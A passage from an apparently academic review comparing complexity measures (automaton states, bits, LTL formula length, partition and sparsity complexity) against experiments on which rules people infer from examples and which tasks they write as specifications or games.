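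The type of memory an automaton needs correctly predicts that "more than half", the only case that needs a stack, would be the slowest and least accurate. But every picture in the main experiment had 15 cars, so "more than half" was true exactly when "more than 7" was, and an automaton with nine states could have checked either. People didn't know the total, so they had to compare two amounts instead of counting up to a fixed number. Since the smallest automaton for these pictures was the same in both cases, the extra 1.2 seconds reflect how people represented the task.

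A further study with 30 people supports this. When the cars stood in two rows arranged by colour, people could judge "more than half" by looking for a car without a partner, which needs no stack. They took 4.2 seconds and were 89 per cent accurate, compared with 6.2 seconds and 79 per cent when the cars were in random positions. The results of the memory experiment are less clear. With four digits to remember, people recalled them worst after sentences about halves, as expected if those sentences use more memory. With six digits this difference disappeared, perhaps because people gave up on the digits.

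"Less than 8" is true exactly when "more than 7" is false, so their automata need the same number of states, but people found "less than 8" harder. Feldman found something similar for concepts and their opposites.

### The coffee errand and the parity rule

State count best predicts a rule's cost when the rule never finishes and has neither redundant states nor a counting shortcut. Oprea designed six of the 14 rules to compare state counts. Among these six, every four-state rule cost more than every three-state rule, and every three-state rule cost more than the two-state one. A learner that prefers fewer states will therefore often prefer rules that people find less tiresome to follow.

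The coffee errand, however, does finish. Suppose a person sees a random series of "coffee" and "office" events and has to type x until the errand is complete and y from then on. This rule has three states, two extra arrows and an absorbing state. Oprea did not test it, but we can use the regressions to predict its results and compare them with those observed for the parity rule.

| | Coffee errand, predicted | Parity rule, observed |
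|---|---|---|
| States | 3 | 2 |
| Cost | $1.05 | $1.00 |
| Seconds | 23 | 60 |
| Runs with a mistake | 3% | 17% |

People would probably dislike the two rules about equally, even though the errand has one more state. They should carry out the errand much faster and with fewer mistakes than the other rule. Part of that advantage comes from the twenty-event format, in which the errand would be complete after four events on average. If the coffee and offices were far apart, people would spend longer in the first two states, and the gap in time and mistakes would probably narrow.

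## Which automaton do people infer from examples?

People infer some two-state automata more than three times as often as others, although a learner that minimises states or bits treats them all as equally simple. A third state makes a rule harder to infer, but the kind of rule matters much more. The main evidence comes from an experiment in which people, like an automaton learner, saw a sequence and had to work out which automaton had produced it.

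### Eight hidden automata

Kendall and Oprea ran the experiment online with 200 people. In each of eight tasks, the computer showed twelve random letters, a or b, one at a time. After each letter, it showed a hidden automaton's output, x or y. People knew only that the rule was not random and might depend on the a's and b's.

Twelve more letters then appeared, and people typed the output they expected after each one, without feedback. Finally, they described the rule in words. If the computer picked the task for payment, each correct prediction earned 35 cents. People also had a reason to describe the rule carefully, because there was a one in ten chance that a graduate student in a quantitative field would have to predict new outputs from the description alone, and its writer would earn 35 cents for each correct prediction.

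Kendall and Oprea counted an automaton as inferred if at least 11 of the 12 predictions matched it. Random guessing would meet this threshold about three times in a thousand.

For 99 of the participants, only one automaton with fewer than four states fitted the twelve steps they saw. The experiment left out automata with absorbing states or with states they can leave but never re-enter. A program that searched the remaining automata would therefore have solved every task, whereas people solved 41 per cent. Inattention does not seem to explain the difference, because 94 per cent of people inferred at least one automaton.

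Four of the automata had two states, one that outputs x and one that outputs y. In the table, "switch" means the output changes to the other letter.

| Process | Output after a | Output after b | Arrows | People who inferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | switch | switch | 2 | 76% |
| Instruct | x | y | 4 | 64% |
| Hybrid | x | switch | 3 | 35% |
| Switch | same as before | switch | 4 | 22% |

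All four processes have everyday counterparts. Day and night alternate whatever anyone does, as in an autonomous process. A tit-for-tat player, who copies the opponent's last move, follows an instruct process. Voters who replace the governing party whenever the economy is bad follow a switch process.

### Equal length, unequal difficulty

All four processes have the same number of states and take 6 bits in the simple code for automata (four for the next states and two for the outputs), so neither measure gives a learner a reason to prefer one of them.

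Using fewer bits to encode staying in the same state narrowed the gap between the coffee errand and the parity rule, but it does not help here. If staying has probability 3/4, the autonomous process takes 10 bits, the hybrid 8.4, and the instruct and switch processes 6.8 each. The autonomous process, which people find easiest, now has the longest description, and the code still does not distinguish instruct from switch.

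The instruct and switch processes also have the same number of arrows. Apart from their letters, they match the rules "x until b, y until a" and "x until a, y until a". People would pay the same amount to avoid carrying out either rule, yet they inferred the instruct process almost three times as often as the switch process.

The likely reason is that the processes differ in how much a person can learn from one clue at a time. In the instruct process, the latest input alone determines the output, so comparing the two rows of letters reveals a perfect match. The switch process is a running parity rule, which gives y whenever the number of b's so far is odd. The outputs x and y are about equally common after either input, and the previous output doesn't help by itself either. A person has to consider the latest input and the previous output together, with no partial success to encourage them.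 In the hybrid process, every a leads to x, so a person can find part of the rule from the input alone.

Slips could also have lowered the score for the switch process. Because people got no feedback, someone who knew the rule but mistyped one output might build on that mistake and get all the later outputs wrong. But the same can happen in the autonomous process, which people inferred most often. Slips in prediction also cannot explain why 56 per cent of people correctly described the instruct process in words but only 19 per cent did so for the switch process.

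### Counting patterns instead of states

Two measures that Kendall and Oprea adapted from economic theory do separate these processes. Both concern what a person must notice in the data to predict the next output.

A pattern specifies one or more recent letters, either inputs or outputs, and the output that always follows them. Partition complexity is the smallest number of patterns that covers every step, with exactly one pattern applying at each. Sparsity complexity is the smallest number of letters that a person has to check. For the two-state processes, the patterns are:

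- **Autonomous:** after output x comes y, and after output y comes x. This takes two patterns and one letter to check.
- **Instruct:** input a gives x, and input b gives y. This also takes two patterns and one letter.
- **Hybrid:** input a gives x, input b after output x gives y, and input b after output y gives x. This takes three patterns and two letters.
- **Switch:** input a after x gives x, a after y gives y, b after x gives y, and b after y gives x. This takes four patterns and two letters. No shorter list works, because every pattern has to mention both the input and the previous output.

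The other four automata extend these processes to three states. The autonomous one repeats x, y, x, so each output matches the one three steps earlier. The instruct one gives y only when the last two inputs were both b, which takes three patterns: a, b after a, and b after b. In the hybrid, consecutive b's move the automaton round a cycle of three states, and an a sends it back to the start. Only one of the three states gives y. This automaton takes five patterns and up to four letters.

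The three-state switch process has no finite list of patterns. Each b moves the automaton one step round a cycle with outputs x, y, x, and each a leaves it in place. Two of the states output x, and they look the same on the screen during a long run of a's. However many recent letters a person checks, a longer run of a's can hide the information they need. Kendall and Oprea therefore rank this process as the most complex of the eight.

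The *Supplement to "On the complexity of forming mental models"* (2024) gives the values for all eight automata:

| Process | States | Bits | Patterns | Letters to check | Inferred | Described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 76% | 69% |
| Instruct | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 64% | 56% |
| Hybrid | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 35% | 20% |
| Switch | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 22% | 19% |
| Autonomous | 3 | 12.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 56% |
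| Hybrid | 3 | 12.5 | 5 | 4 | 29% | 8% |
| Instruct | 3 | 12.5 | 3 | 2 | 22% | 15% |
| Switch | 3 | 12.5 | no finite number | no finite number | 5% | 2% |

On average, people inferred 49 per cent of the two-state automata and 32 per cent of the three-state ones, a difference of 17 percentage points. The gap between the easiest and hardest automata was 54 points for those with two states and 68 for those with three. Adding a third state lowered success by 3 points for the autonomous process but by 41 for the instruct process.

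The result for the three-state autonomous process is especially hard to explain by description length. People saw 13 outputs, including the initial one, and listing them takes 13 bits. Describing the automaton takes 12.5 bits, barely less than listing the outputs. Yet 73 per cent of people found it, more than three times as many as found the switch process with half the description length.

The 29 per cent for the three-state hybrid is probably too high. Kendall and Oprea used four different sequences for each automaton, and in one of the four for this hybrid, all twelve outputs that people had to predict were x, so anyone who typed x every time would have scored full marks. Half the people given that sequence passed, but none of them could describe the rule.

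### How the fourteen measures compare

Kendall and Oprea compared 14 measures of complexity. To see what their comparison involves, take two attempts at automata of different complexity, one successful and one not. A useful measure should usually give the lower complexity to the automaton that the person inferred. The published success rates yield these figures, where 50 per cent would mean no relationship:

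| Measure | Pairs in which the simpler automaton was the one inferred |
|---|---|
| States | 67% |
| Logic gates needed to build the automaton as a circuit | 73% |
| Arrows | 78% |
| Patterns (partition complexity) | 83% |
| Letters to check (sparsity complexity) | 84% |

State count has some predictive value, but it is the weakest of the five measures. Measures computed only from the strings of letters did even worse, including the Lempel–Ziv measure and another approximation to Kolmogorov complexity. The outputs of the two-state instruct process average 5 on the Lempel–Ziv measure and those of the three-state hybrid average 3.5, although people inferred the instruct process more than twice as often. The outputs of an instruct process look irregular because they copy random inputs, but a person who can see the inputs doesn't need to find regularity in the outputs alone. A fairer test would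 use the length of the shortest program that turns the inputs into the outputs, but Kendall and Oprea knew of no way to approximate this.

Eight automata are a small sample for choosing among 14 measures, and the best measure will look good partly by luck. Kendall and Oprea also had to make choices when adapting partition and sparsity complexity, such as what counts as a pattern. Their statistical tests separate these two measures from the other 12, but the tests use 792 attempts at the same eight automata. They are therefore weak evidence of how the measures would do on other automata.

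Kendall and Oprea also argue that people find the same automata difficult, rather than each having a talent for different ones. For each automaton, they took the people who had inferred it and calculated their average success over all eight. This average was higher for harder automata, with a correlation of 0.97. However, the average includes the automaton used to select the group, on which everyone in the group succeeded by definition. This raises the average more for harder automata, so a near-perfect correlation would appear even if people's successes on different automata were unrelated. The time people took is better evidence that some automata are harder on average. The median time for the twelve predictions ranged from 39 seconds for the two-state autonomous process to 103 seconds for the three-state switch.

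### When several automata fit

The other 101 participants worked with the same eight processes, but between 2 and 20 automata with two or three states fitted the twelve steps they saw. They had to choose among the automata that fitted, as an automaton learner usually does.

In the instruct task, for example, the first twelve inputs were b, a, b, a, seven b's and an a. The output was x after every a and y after every b. The instruct process fits this, but so does a hybrid in which b always gives y and each a switches the output. The two differ only after two a's in a row, which never occurred in those twelve steps. Both automata have two states and take 6 bits, so a learner that minimises states or bits could return either one. The instruct process has two patterns and the hybrid has three. 84 per cent of people made predictions that matched one of the fitting automata, and 69 per cent matched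 the instruct process.

Across all eight tasks, Kendall and Oprea used people's predictions to estimate which automaton each person was using. The answer was clear in 58 per cent of cases. In those cases, people used the automaton with the lowest partition or sparsity complexity more than two thirds of the time, whereas choosing at random among the automata that fit would have picked it less than a third of the time. People also chose the automaton that was simplest by every other measure tested, including state count, more often than chance.

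State count was at some disadvantage in this comparison because Kendall and Oprea averaged over automata that tied for simplest instead of adding them together, and a coarse measure like state count produces more ties. The estimates are also indirect, since they are inferred from only twelve predictions. Uppal, Ferdinand and Marzen offer some reassurance in *Inferring an Observer's Prediction Strategy in Sequence Learning Experiments*. They show that, for some simple random sequences, the type of model an idealised observer uses can be recovered from its predictions, though not always the model's exact numbers.

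Having more automata to choose from raised the success rate from 41 to 51 per cent. The number of fitting automata did not predict where the rate rose, which suggests that people looked for particular kinds of rule rather than finding a fitting one by chance. The largest rise, from 29 to 55 per cent, was for the three-state hybrid, but it is hard to interpret because the twelve correct outputs in that task were again all x.

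### Predicting a rule and describing it

People described a correct rule about two thirds as often as they predicted correctly, and about half as often when the automaton had three states. Some described the rule exactly, writing for example that two b's in a row produce y and anything else produces x. Others predicted well but wrote that the outputs seemed random.

Kendall and Oprea take this gap as evidence that people learn much of a rule without being aware of it. That may be right, but the problem with the three-state hybrid accounts for some of the most striking cases. One person who had passed that task wrote that there would be "more x's than y's" and admitted not understanding the pattern. Somebody who had typed x throughout might write the same thing. The gap exists for the other processes too, though it is small for the two-state switch (22 per cent against 19).

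The descriptions also show that when people failed, it was rarely because they had found a more complicated rule that fitted. About 17 per cent of the descriptions were too complicated for a three-state automaton, and almost none of these fitted the letters people had seen.

Psychologists have studied unconscious learning of automata since the 1960s, in experiments on artificial grammar learning. In a typical experiment, people study strings of letters generated by a small automaton, without knowing that the strings follow rules. They are then told that rules exist and asked to judge which new strings follow them. They do better than chance even when they can't state the rules. But people can often sort strings correctly by noticing familiar pairs and triples of letters, so success doesn't show that they have inferred the automaton. The classic design also uses only one automaton, so it can't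 show which automata people find simpler.

### Other hidden rules

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Kendall and Oprea's experiment, but other studies have used processes of the same form. The closest is *Why some simple probabilistic rules are difficult to learn* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2024). People predicted whether an "alien" would choose heads or tails, given its last choice and another player's. The alien followed its rule 80 per cent of the time. One rule was to alternate, which is the two-state autonomous process. Another was to choose heads if the two players' last choices matched and tails if they did not. This is a switch process, because the alien repeats its last choice when the other player picks heads and changes it when the other player picks tails.

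People quickly learned to predict the alternating alien, but those who faced the matching rule were still close to chance after 320 rounds. The contrast between the autonomous and switch processes therefore extends beyond Kendall and Oprea's letters and short sequences.

Rock, paper, scissors provides a test with more events and outputs. In one of the experiments Brockbank and Vul ran for *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs, which followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports the detailed results of that experiment.

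| What the program's next move depends on | States | Patterns | Moves to check | Rounds people won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own last move, or the player's (four programs) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 58–67% |
| Its own last move and whether it won, lost or drew (two programs) | 3 | 9 | 2 | 40–41% |

The complexity values follow from the measures' definitions and were not reported in the study. All six programs need three states, one for each move the program can make, and their tables are the same size. Partition and sparsity complexity both predict the drop of about 20 points, but state count does not. This supports the two measures better than the original comparison does, because nobody chose the measures with these games in mind. Against the seventh program, which also took account of its previous change of move, people won no more than the third of rounds expected by chance.

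These studies disagree about why people miss such rules. Cross and colleagues had a program built on the language model GPT-4o play the same opponents. It had similar difficulties to people, but won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven once it received a description of the opponent's strategy. They suggest that the main obstacle is thinking of the right rule. There is evidence that people have other difficulties too. In *Bounded hypothesis testing underlying human learning of probabilistic rules* (2025), Chen, Teng and colleagues report that people still struggled with the matching rule even when questions during the task revealed the possible rules. They explain that people move from one hypothesis to similar ones as evidence accumulates, which makes the matching rule harder to reach.

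Much larger automata are harder to learn, though the evidence does not isolate the effect of state count. Buchner and Funke (1993), in *Finite-state Automata*, had 68 students explore two unknown devices by pressing buttons. One had 9 states and 39 transitions, and the other had 46 states and 304 transitions. Students knew less about the larger device in later tests. But they had only 100 moves to explore each device, so they could have tried at most a third of the larger one's transitions. Each state also had its own display, so students never had to infer a hidden state from the history.

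Comparing buttons within each device is more informative, because the number of states is the same. One button sent the device back to its starting state regardless of the other settings. Another was a mode switch that changed what a third set of buttons did. Students learned the reset button much better than the mode switch. This fits sparsity complexity, since predicting the effect of a reset means checking one button, while predicting the effect of a mode means checking at least two.

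Memory is another possible limit. In *Humans are resource-rational predictors in a sequence learning task*, people predicted sequences from hidden Markov models, which resemble automata with random transitions. The researchers measured how many bits of information about the current hidden state each person's predictions reflected. Most people predicted nearly as accurately as that amount of information allowed, but scored well below the best achievable. Those who used more information also did better on a test of working memory. Part of the difficulty may therefore be keeping track of the current state, which the length of the whole rule does not measure.

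A compact rule does not by itself make behaviour predictable, according to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact* (Popowski, 2026). People predicted what an algorithm would do with 85 per cent accuracy when it met three conditions, which Popowski calls availability, compactness and alignment, and with 54 per cent accuracy when it did not. Meeting only one or two of the conditions had no detectable benefit.

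### From letters to errands

Kendall and Oprea's automata differed from most real tasks. There were only two events, the letters had no meaning, and no automaton had an absorbing state, so nothing was ever finished. The three-state processes also covered only four of the 356 types that meet the same conditions.

These differences matter for tasks like the coffee errand, which is done once and then stays done. Partition complexity ignores any exceptions in a finite stretch at the start of the data. Everything before the errand is completed falls into that stretch, and a single pattern ("the output is always *done*") covers the rest, so the measure is useless for tasks with an absorbing state.

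If the agent keeps delivering coffee, the measure applies, but it oddly ties this task with the process that only 5 per cent of people inferred. Suppose the output is y at each delivery and x otherwise. "Empty-handed" and "carrying" then both give x, and the automaton stays in either state when the event is "nothing". After a long enough walk, the output no longer shows whether the agent has coffee, just as a run of a's doesn't show the state of the three-state switch process, so no finite list of patterns is enough. The rule "visit the coffee machine an even number of times" takes six patterns and two letters if the output shows at each step whether the count is even.

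People seem unlikely to find the parity rule easier to infer than repeated delivery from watching the agent, because they would probably notice whether it was carrying a cup. If people can check "has coffee" directly, repeated delivery takes only four patterns: an office visit with coffee gives y, and an office visit without coffee, a coffee event and "nothing" all give x. It then has fewer patterns than the parity rule and the same number of things to check. Nobody seems to have tested this with people, but it suggests that pattern counts depend on which features people notice, just as formula lengths depend on the vocabulary.

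## Are the tasks people set short in states, bits or formula length?

Most rules that people write down are short in states, bits and LTL formula length when each is measured by itself. But people often set a task as a list of small rules, and a single automaton for the whole list can be enormous. The measures also disagree about counting and parity. Counting makes automata and formulas longer but only changes a number in an English sentence. Parity rules have some of the smallest automata, but none of the common patterns in the collections below is a parity rule.

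### Seven tasks on three measures

Suppose the toy office has five marked places, A to E, each with its own event, and a sixth event, "nothing", for every other square. The bit counts in this table come from the simple code for automata with these six events. The LTL column gives the lengths of the formulas described below, which may not be the shortest possible.

| Task | States | Bits | Symbols in LTL |
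|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Visit A, B, C, D and E in that order | 6 | 99 | 14 |
| The same, without reaching any place too early | 7 | 125 | 22 |
| Visit all five places in any order | 32 | 992 | 14 |
| Visit A at least three times | 4 | 52 | 10 |
| Visit A exactly once | 3 | 32 | 9 |
| Visit A an even number of times | 2 | 14 | no formula exists |

To check that an agent visits five places in a set order, an automaton only has to track how many of them the agent has visited in that order. This number runs from zero to five, so six states are enough. The formula for this task is "eventually (A and eventually (B and eventually (C and eventually (D and eventually E))))", which has five places, five uses of "eventually" and four of "and".

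This rule lets the agent pass through C on its way to A, provided that it comes back to C after B. Forbidding that adds just one state to the automaton, for failure. The formula grows from 14 symbols to 22 because it needs a separate clause, such as "no B until A", for each neighbouring pair of places.

If the order doesn't matter, the automaton has to remember which places the agent has visited, and each set of visited places needs its own state. Any two different sets differ in at least one place, which is in one set but not in the other. If the agent then visits every place except that one, it completes the task in one case but not in the other, so the automaton can't have been in the same state for both. Five places have 2⁵, or 32, possible sets. The formula is "eventually A and eventually B and eventually C and eventually D and eventually E", which again has 14 symbols.

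An automaton needs n + 1 states for the task of visiting n places in a fixed order and 2ⁿ states for visiting them in any order, but the formulas for both tasks have 3n − 1 symbols. With ten places, the fixed order takes 11 states and the free order takes 1,024, while each formula has 29 symbols.

This difference affects how much evidence a learner needs. Under the guarantee for MDL learners, about 750 traces are enough to keep the error on the fixed-order task to 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 7,000 for the free-order task. Yet a person could do the free-order errand with a pencil and a list of five places. Ticks on the list can record any of the 32 combinations, whereas a single automaton needs a separate state for each one. Five two-state automata, one for each place, would take only 70 bits in total.

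"At least n times" takes n + 1 states, one for each count from zero to n. The LTL formula for at least three visits to A is "eventually (A and next eventually (A and next eventually A))", where "next" moves on to the following event. Without "next", a single visit could satisfy all three mentions of A. For n visits, the formula has 4n − 2 symbols. "At least 100 times" therefore takes 398 symbols, along with 101 states and about 4,100 bits. In English it is no longer than "at least three times", because people have numerals. People also find counting easier than following an equally long chain of states.

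"Exactly once" needs three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. Its formula is "not A until (A and not next eventually A)", which means that a first visit happens and no other follows.

The parity rule needs only two states, "even" and "odd", but no LTL formula can express it. The proof uses traces that contain only visits to A. Every formula settles on these traces, meaning that beyond some length it is true of all of them or false of all of them. A formula that only names an event clearly settles. Combining settled formulas with "and" or "or", or negating one, gives another settled formula, and "next" only moves the settling point by one event.

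"Until" takes slightly more work, and "eventually" and "always" can both be built from it. Suppose P and Q have both settled once a trace is longer than N events.

- If Q has settled on true, "P until Q" is true of all longer traces.
- If P and Q have both settled on false, "P until Q" is false of all longer traces.
- If P has settled on true and Q on false, the answer depends only on the last N events. These are the same in every longer trace, so "P until Q" has settled too.

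Every formula therefore settles, but a parity rule never does, because each further visit changes the answer.

### "Exactly one" and "an odd number"

The measures can lead a learner to the wrong task even when all the examples are correct. Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver exactly one coffee and labels six short traces, where a is a delivery and b is any other event.

- **Successes:** a, ab, ba
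- **Failures:** the empty trace, b, aa

One state is not enough, because a one-state automaton accepts either everything or nothing. With two states, the examples determine every entry in the table. The start state must be non-accepting, because the empty trace is a failure. From the start state, a must lead to the other state, which must be accepting, because the trace a is a success, and b must lead back to the start, because the trace b is a failure. From the accepting state, b must lead back to the same state, because ab is a success, and a must lead to the start, because aa is a failure.

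| Current state | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Accepting | Start |
| Accepting | Start | Accepting |

This is the only two-state automaton that fits, and it means "an odd number of coffees". The intended rule needs three states. The wrong rule is also shorter in bits, 6 against 12.5, so a learner that minimises either measure will return it. Adding bb as a failure, which completes the list of traces with up to two events, would not change the result.

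The shortest trace that separates the two rules is aaa, which has an odd number of deliveries but not exactly one. Labelling it as a failure rules out the parity rule, but six three-state automata then fit the examples. One of them accepts 1, 4, 7, 10, ... deliveries. All six take 12.5 bits. A code that used fewer bits for transitions that stay in the same state would break this tie in favour of "exactly one", because that automaton stays in its "too many" state once it gets there.

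A learner that minimises LTL length can't return the parity rule, but it wouldn't find the intended rule either. With only two events, the eight-symbol formula "b until (a and not next eventually a)" expresses "exactly one". Dropping "eventually" leaves a seven-symbol formula that still fits the six original examples, but means that the first delivery is not immediately followed by another. To rule this out, the designer would have to label aba as a failure.

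Most people who saw the six traces would probably choose "exactly one", because people find parity rules hard to infer from examples. This prediction is extrapolated from the earlier experiments, which did not test this pair of rules.

### Rules that engineers write

The seven tasks above are invented, so they can't show which kinds of task people actually set. One large collection of real ones comes from software engineering. Finite-state verification tools check automatically whether a model of a system meets a requirement, which engineers have to write in a formal language such as LTL. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 such requirements from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. The systems ranged from communication protocols to avionics and databases.

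Dwyer and colleagues had already proposed a small set of patterns, and they checked each requirement by hand and found that 511 (92 per cent) fitted one. The counts in the table below are theirs. The sizes are for the smallest automaton and a short formula when the rule applies to the whole of a finite trace.

| Pattern | Meaning | Requirements | States | Symbols in LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | every P is followed by an S | 245 | 2 | 5 |
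| Universality | P holds throughout | 119 | 2 | 2 |
| Absence | P never happens | 85 | 2 | 3 |
| Existence | P happens | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Precedence | P never happens before the first S | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Chains | Response or Precedence for sequences of events | 9 | 3 or more | 8 or more |
| Bounded Existence | P happens a limited number of times, such as at most twice | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| None of these | | 44 | | |

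Response, Universality and Absence make up about four fifths of the collection. A Response rule needs only two states, one for "nothing outstanding" and one for "waiting for S". A single S returns the automaton to "nothing outstanding", however many times P has happened.

Of the requirements, 404 (73 per cent) belong to one of the four two-state patterns and apply to the whole run of the system. Some of these are variants that need more states: 41 Response rules forbid some other event between P and S, 8 require S to come immediately after P, and in another 13 requirements the condition that must hold throughout is itself a statement about the future. A two-state automaton can check the remaining 342, or 62 per cent of all requirements, on a finite trace. Many of the original systems were meant to run indefinitely, and checking an endless run takes a different kind of automaton.

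Most of the collected rules are about as small as an automaton can be without being trivial. This supports learners that search for small automata, but it doesn't help them choose between automata of the same size. Parity rules also need only two states, yet none of the patterns is a parity rule.

The absence of parity rules is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the requirements were already in temporal logic when Dwyer and colleagues collected them. Nobody can write a parity rule in LTL, so an engineer who wanted one would have had to use another notation or leave it out. The 44 requirements that fitted no pattern might also include parity rules.

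There is also direct evidence that tools influence what people write. Dwyer's group and their students had written 304 of the requirements, 165 before the pattern system existed and 139 afterwards. Only 5 per cent of the earlier ones applied to just part of a run, such as the time between two events, compared with 33 per cent of the later ones. Several of the more complex patterns, including chains, appeared only in the later group. The projects may also have changed, but people probably wrote more complicated rules once they had templates for them. The collection may therefore be simple partly because longer rules were hard to write.

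The only counting rule in the table comes from the example that Dwyer and colleagues use to introduce the problem: a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. Their LTL version of this one-sentence rule has 40 symbols because it spells out each arrival and departure in turn. If each arrival is a single event, an automaton needs six states: one for "not called", four for zero, one, two or too many arrivals, and one for failure. Counting is therefore shorter in states than in formula length here, the opposite of what happens with places visited in any order.

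### One sentence, several automata

An ordinary sentence often doesn't make clear which automaton its author means. In *PROPEL*, Smith, Avrunin and colleagues tried to apply the patterns to requirements in plain English and found that the patterns missed some differences in meaning. Their example is a rule that a lift closes its doors after somebody pushes the button. This wording leaves unclear whether the doors may close before the first push, whether other events may happen between the push and the closing, and whether the rule applies again after the doors have closed once.

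Smith and colleagues identified six such choices for the Response pattern, each with two options, which makes 64 versions of the rule. Their template for all 64 has three states: before the first push, waiting for the doors, and after the doors have closed. Some versions also need a state for failure. In others, the states before the first push and after the doors have closed behave identically, so a standard procedure would merge them. The smallest automaton for each version therefore has between two and four states.

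In the version that Smith and colleagues work through in detail, people may push the button any number of times, including zero. The doors must close exactly once after a push or series of pushes, and must not close at any other time. Their drawing shows three states and leaves out the failure state. Two of the drawn states are equivalent, and merging them leaves three states in total, including failure. If the doors may close at any time, as long as they also close after every push, two states are enough.

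A learner that minimises states will choose the two-state version whenever it fits the examples. That version is also the most permissive about when the doors may close, which is not necessarily what the author meant. The length of the original sentence can't distinguish between the 64 versions, since all of them could be derived from that sentence.

The same problem affects instructions to visit several places. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) lists 22 patterns for mobile robots. In one, the robot must visit a set of places in any order. In a sequenced visit, it must visit each place after the one before it on the list, but may also pass through later places early. An ordered visit forbids that. These are the three five-place tasks in the first table, with 32, 6 and 7 states respectively. Robot designers therefore have a use for unordered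 sets, which take by far the most states in that table. They also have a use for counting, since the catalogue includes limits on how many times a robot may enter a place.

### Lists of small rules

A requirement in Dwyer and colleagues' collection is usually one of several that a system must meet. Engineers can check each one separately, so they have no reason to combine them into one automaton. Suppose a lift serves five floors, and each floor has a rule that every call is eventually answered. Each rule takes two states and five LTL symbols. Joining the five formulas with "and" gives 29 symbols, but a single automaton for all five rules needs 32 states, because any combination of the five calls may be outstanding.

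An automaton learner that observes the whole system has to find this 32-state machine, although the task's designer may never have thought of it as a single rule. The machine has so many states because it combines independent rules, none of them complicated on its own.

People who are not engineers also build tasks out of parts. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent games in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. Each game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a scoring system. People could explore the room, describe their game in ordinary language, try it out and revise it. Those who finished the study took about 44 minutes on average.

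The final collection has 98 games. Davidson and colleagues translated each one by hand into a program that reads a record of somebody playing and calculates the score. The programs contain 249 components, about two and a half per game. A component is either a rule of play or a condition for setting up the room.

Many of the games involve throwing a ball into a bin. In the program, such a throw has three steps: the player holds the ball, the ball moves without being held, and the ball comes to rest in the bin. A reward machine for one ball can do this with two states:

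| Current state | Ball is held | Ball is moving freely | Ball rests in the bin | Ball rests elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not thrown | Thrown | Not thrown | Not thrown | Not thrown |
| Thrown | Thrown | Thrown | Not thrown, and 1 point | Not thrown |

"Thrown" here includes the time when the player is still holding the ball, which does not need a separate state. The LTL formula for one successful throw has 13 symbols. The most popular kind of game therefore needs few states, but its formula is nearly as long as the one for visiting five places.

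### Games that need counting

Since the instructions demanded a scoring system, counting appears throughout the games and can't be taken as something people chose freely. Whether it makes an automaton larger depends on what the player has to count:

- **One point for every ball in the bin.** The reward machine above does this for one ball without any extra states, because each point is added to a total outside the machine.
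- **A game that ends after five throws.** The machine has to know how many throws there have been, so it needs 11 states: two for each count from zero to four, and one for the end of the game.
- **A point for each different ball that lands in the bin.** The machine has to remember which balls have already scored. With five balls that takes at least 32 states, just as visiting five places in any order does.

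The language that Davidson and colleagues designed has an operator for each of these cases. One operator counts every success, another counts each object only once, and a numerical comparison can end the game. The paper does not report how many games use each operator, but Davidson and colleagues extended the language when they met games it could not express, so the operators reflect what people asked for. Switching from counting every success to counting each ball once changes one word in this language, but it can multiply the number of states in an automaton by 32.

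Some games with unordered sets don't need the large automaton. In one, a pillow has to come to rest near the centre of the room while a pink, a blue and a brown object are also there. The player can bring the three objects in any order, and the automaton doesn't need states to record which ones have arrived, because the program can check where they are when the pillow lands. Rules about how the room must look at the end of the game, such as having a watch on a shelf, work in the same way. The automaton needs the extra states when the program can't tell from the room which parts of the set are done, as when the player has to visit five places. Tidying five toys into a drawer doesn't need them, because the program can check what is in the drawer.

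The language has addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, but no operator for the remainder after division. A game that gave points for an even number of throws would need something like it. Since Davidson and colleagues added what the games required to the language, the missing operator suggests that none of the 98 games depended on parity. They left out two games because of their complexity and six because they were unclear or not fully specified, so the collection may look a little simpler than what people proposed.

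### Common parts and unusual ones

Davidson and colleagues also counted how often the building blocks of the games recurred. They defined each block as a condition and its place in time, such as "at one moment, the player holds an object", and ignored which object it was. This gave 126 different blocks. The five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, and 63 appeared only once.

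These figures suggest that a code based on frequency would shorten the descriptions of most games. The percentages imply about 525 occurrences, and the most common structure, an object moving without being held, accounts for 62 of them. An efficient code would use about 3 bits for that structure and about 9 for one that appeared only once, while a code that gave all 126 structures equal length would use about 7 bits for each. A learner that already had short names for the common structures could therefore describe a typical throwing game briefly, but it would still need long descriptions for the unusual conditions that people like to add. In one game, for example, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

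However, combining frequent parts is not enough to make a natural task. Davidson and colleagues fitted the probabilities of a grammar to the 98 games and used it to generate more than six million random programs. Language-of-thought models use the same kind of grammar to give rules their description lengths. Only 11 of the programs passed a set of basic checks that all 98 human games passed. Many of these checks concern plain faults, such as introducing an object and never using it, so the low number is better evidence of how a simple grammar generates programs than of which tasks people prefer.

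Other failures bear more closely on simplicity. In one rule that Davidson and colleagues give as an example, the player holds a ball, then a block stays on the desk, and then a bin is upside down. The rule has three steps, like the throwing rule, and an automaton for it would be small, but it seems odd because the steps are unconnected. When the researchers removed from their game-generating program the features that check for such connections, the share of its games in which people's recorded play had satisfied every part fell from 76 to 61 per cent.

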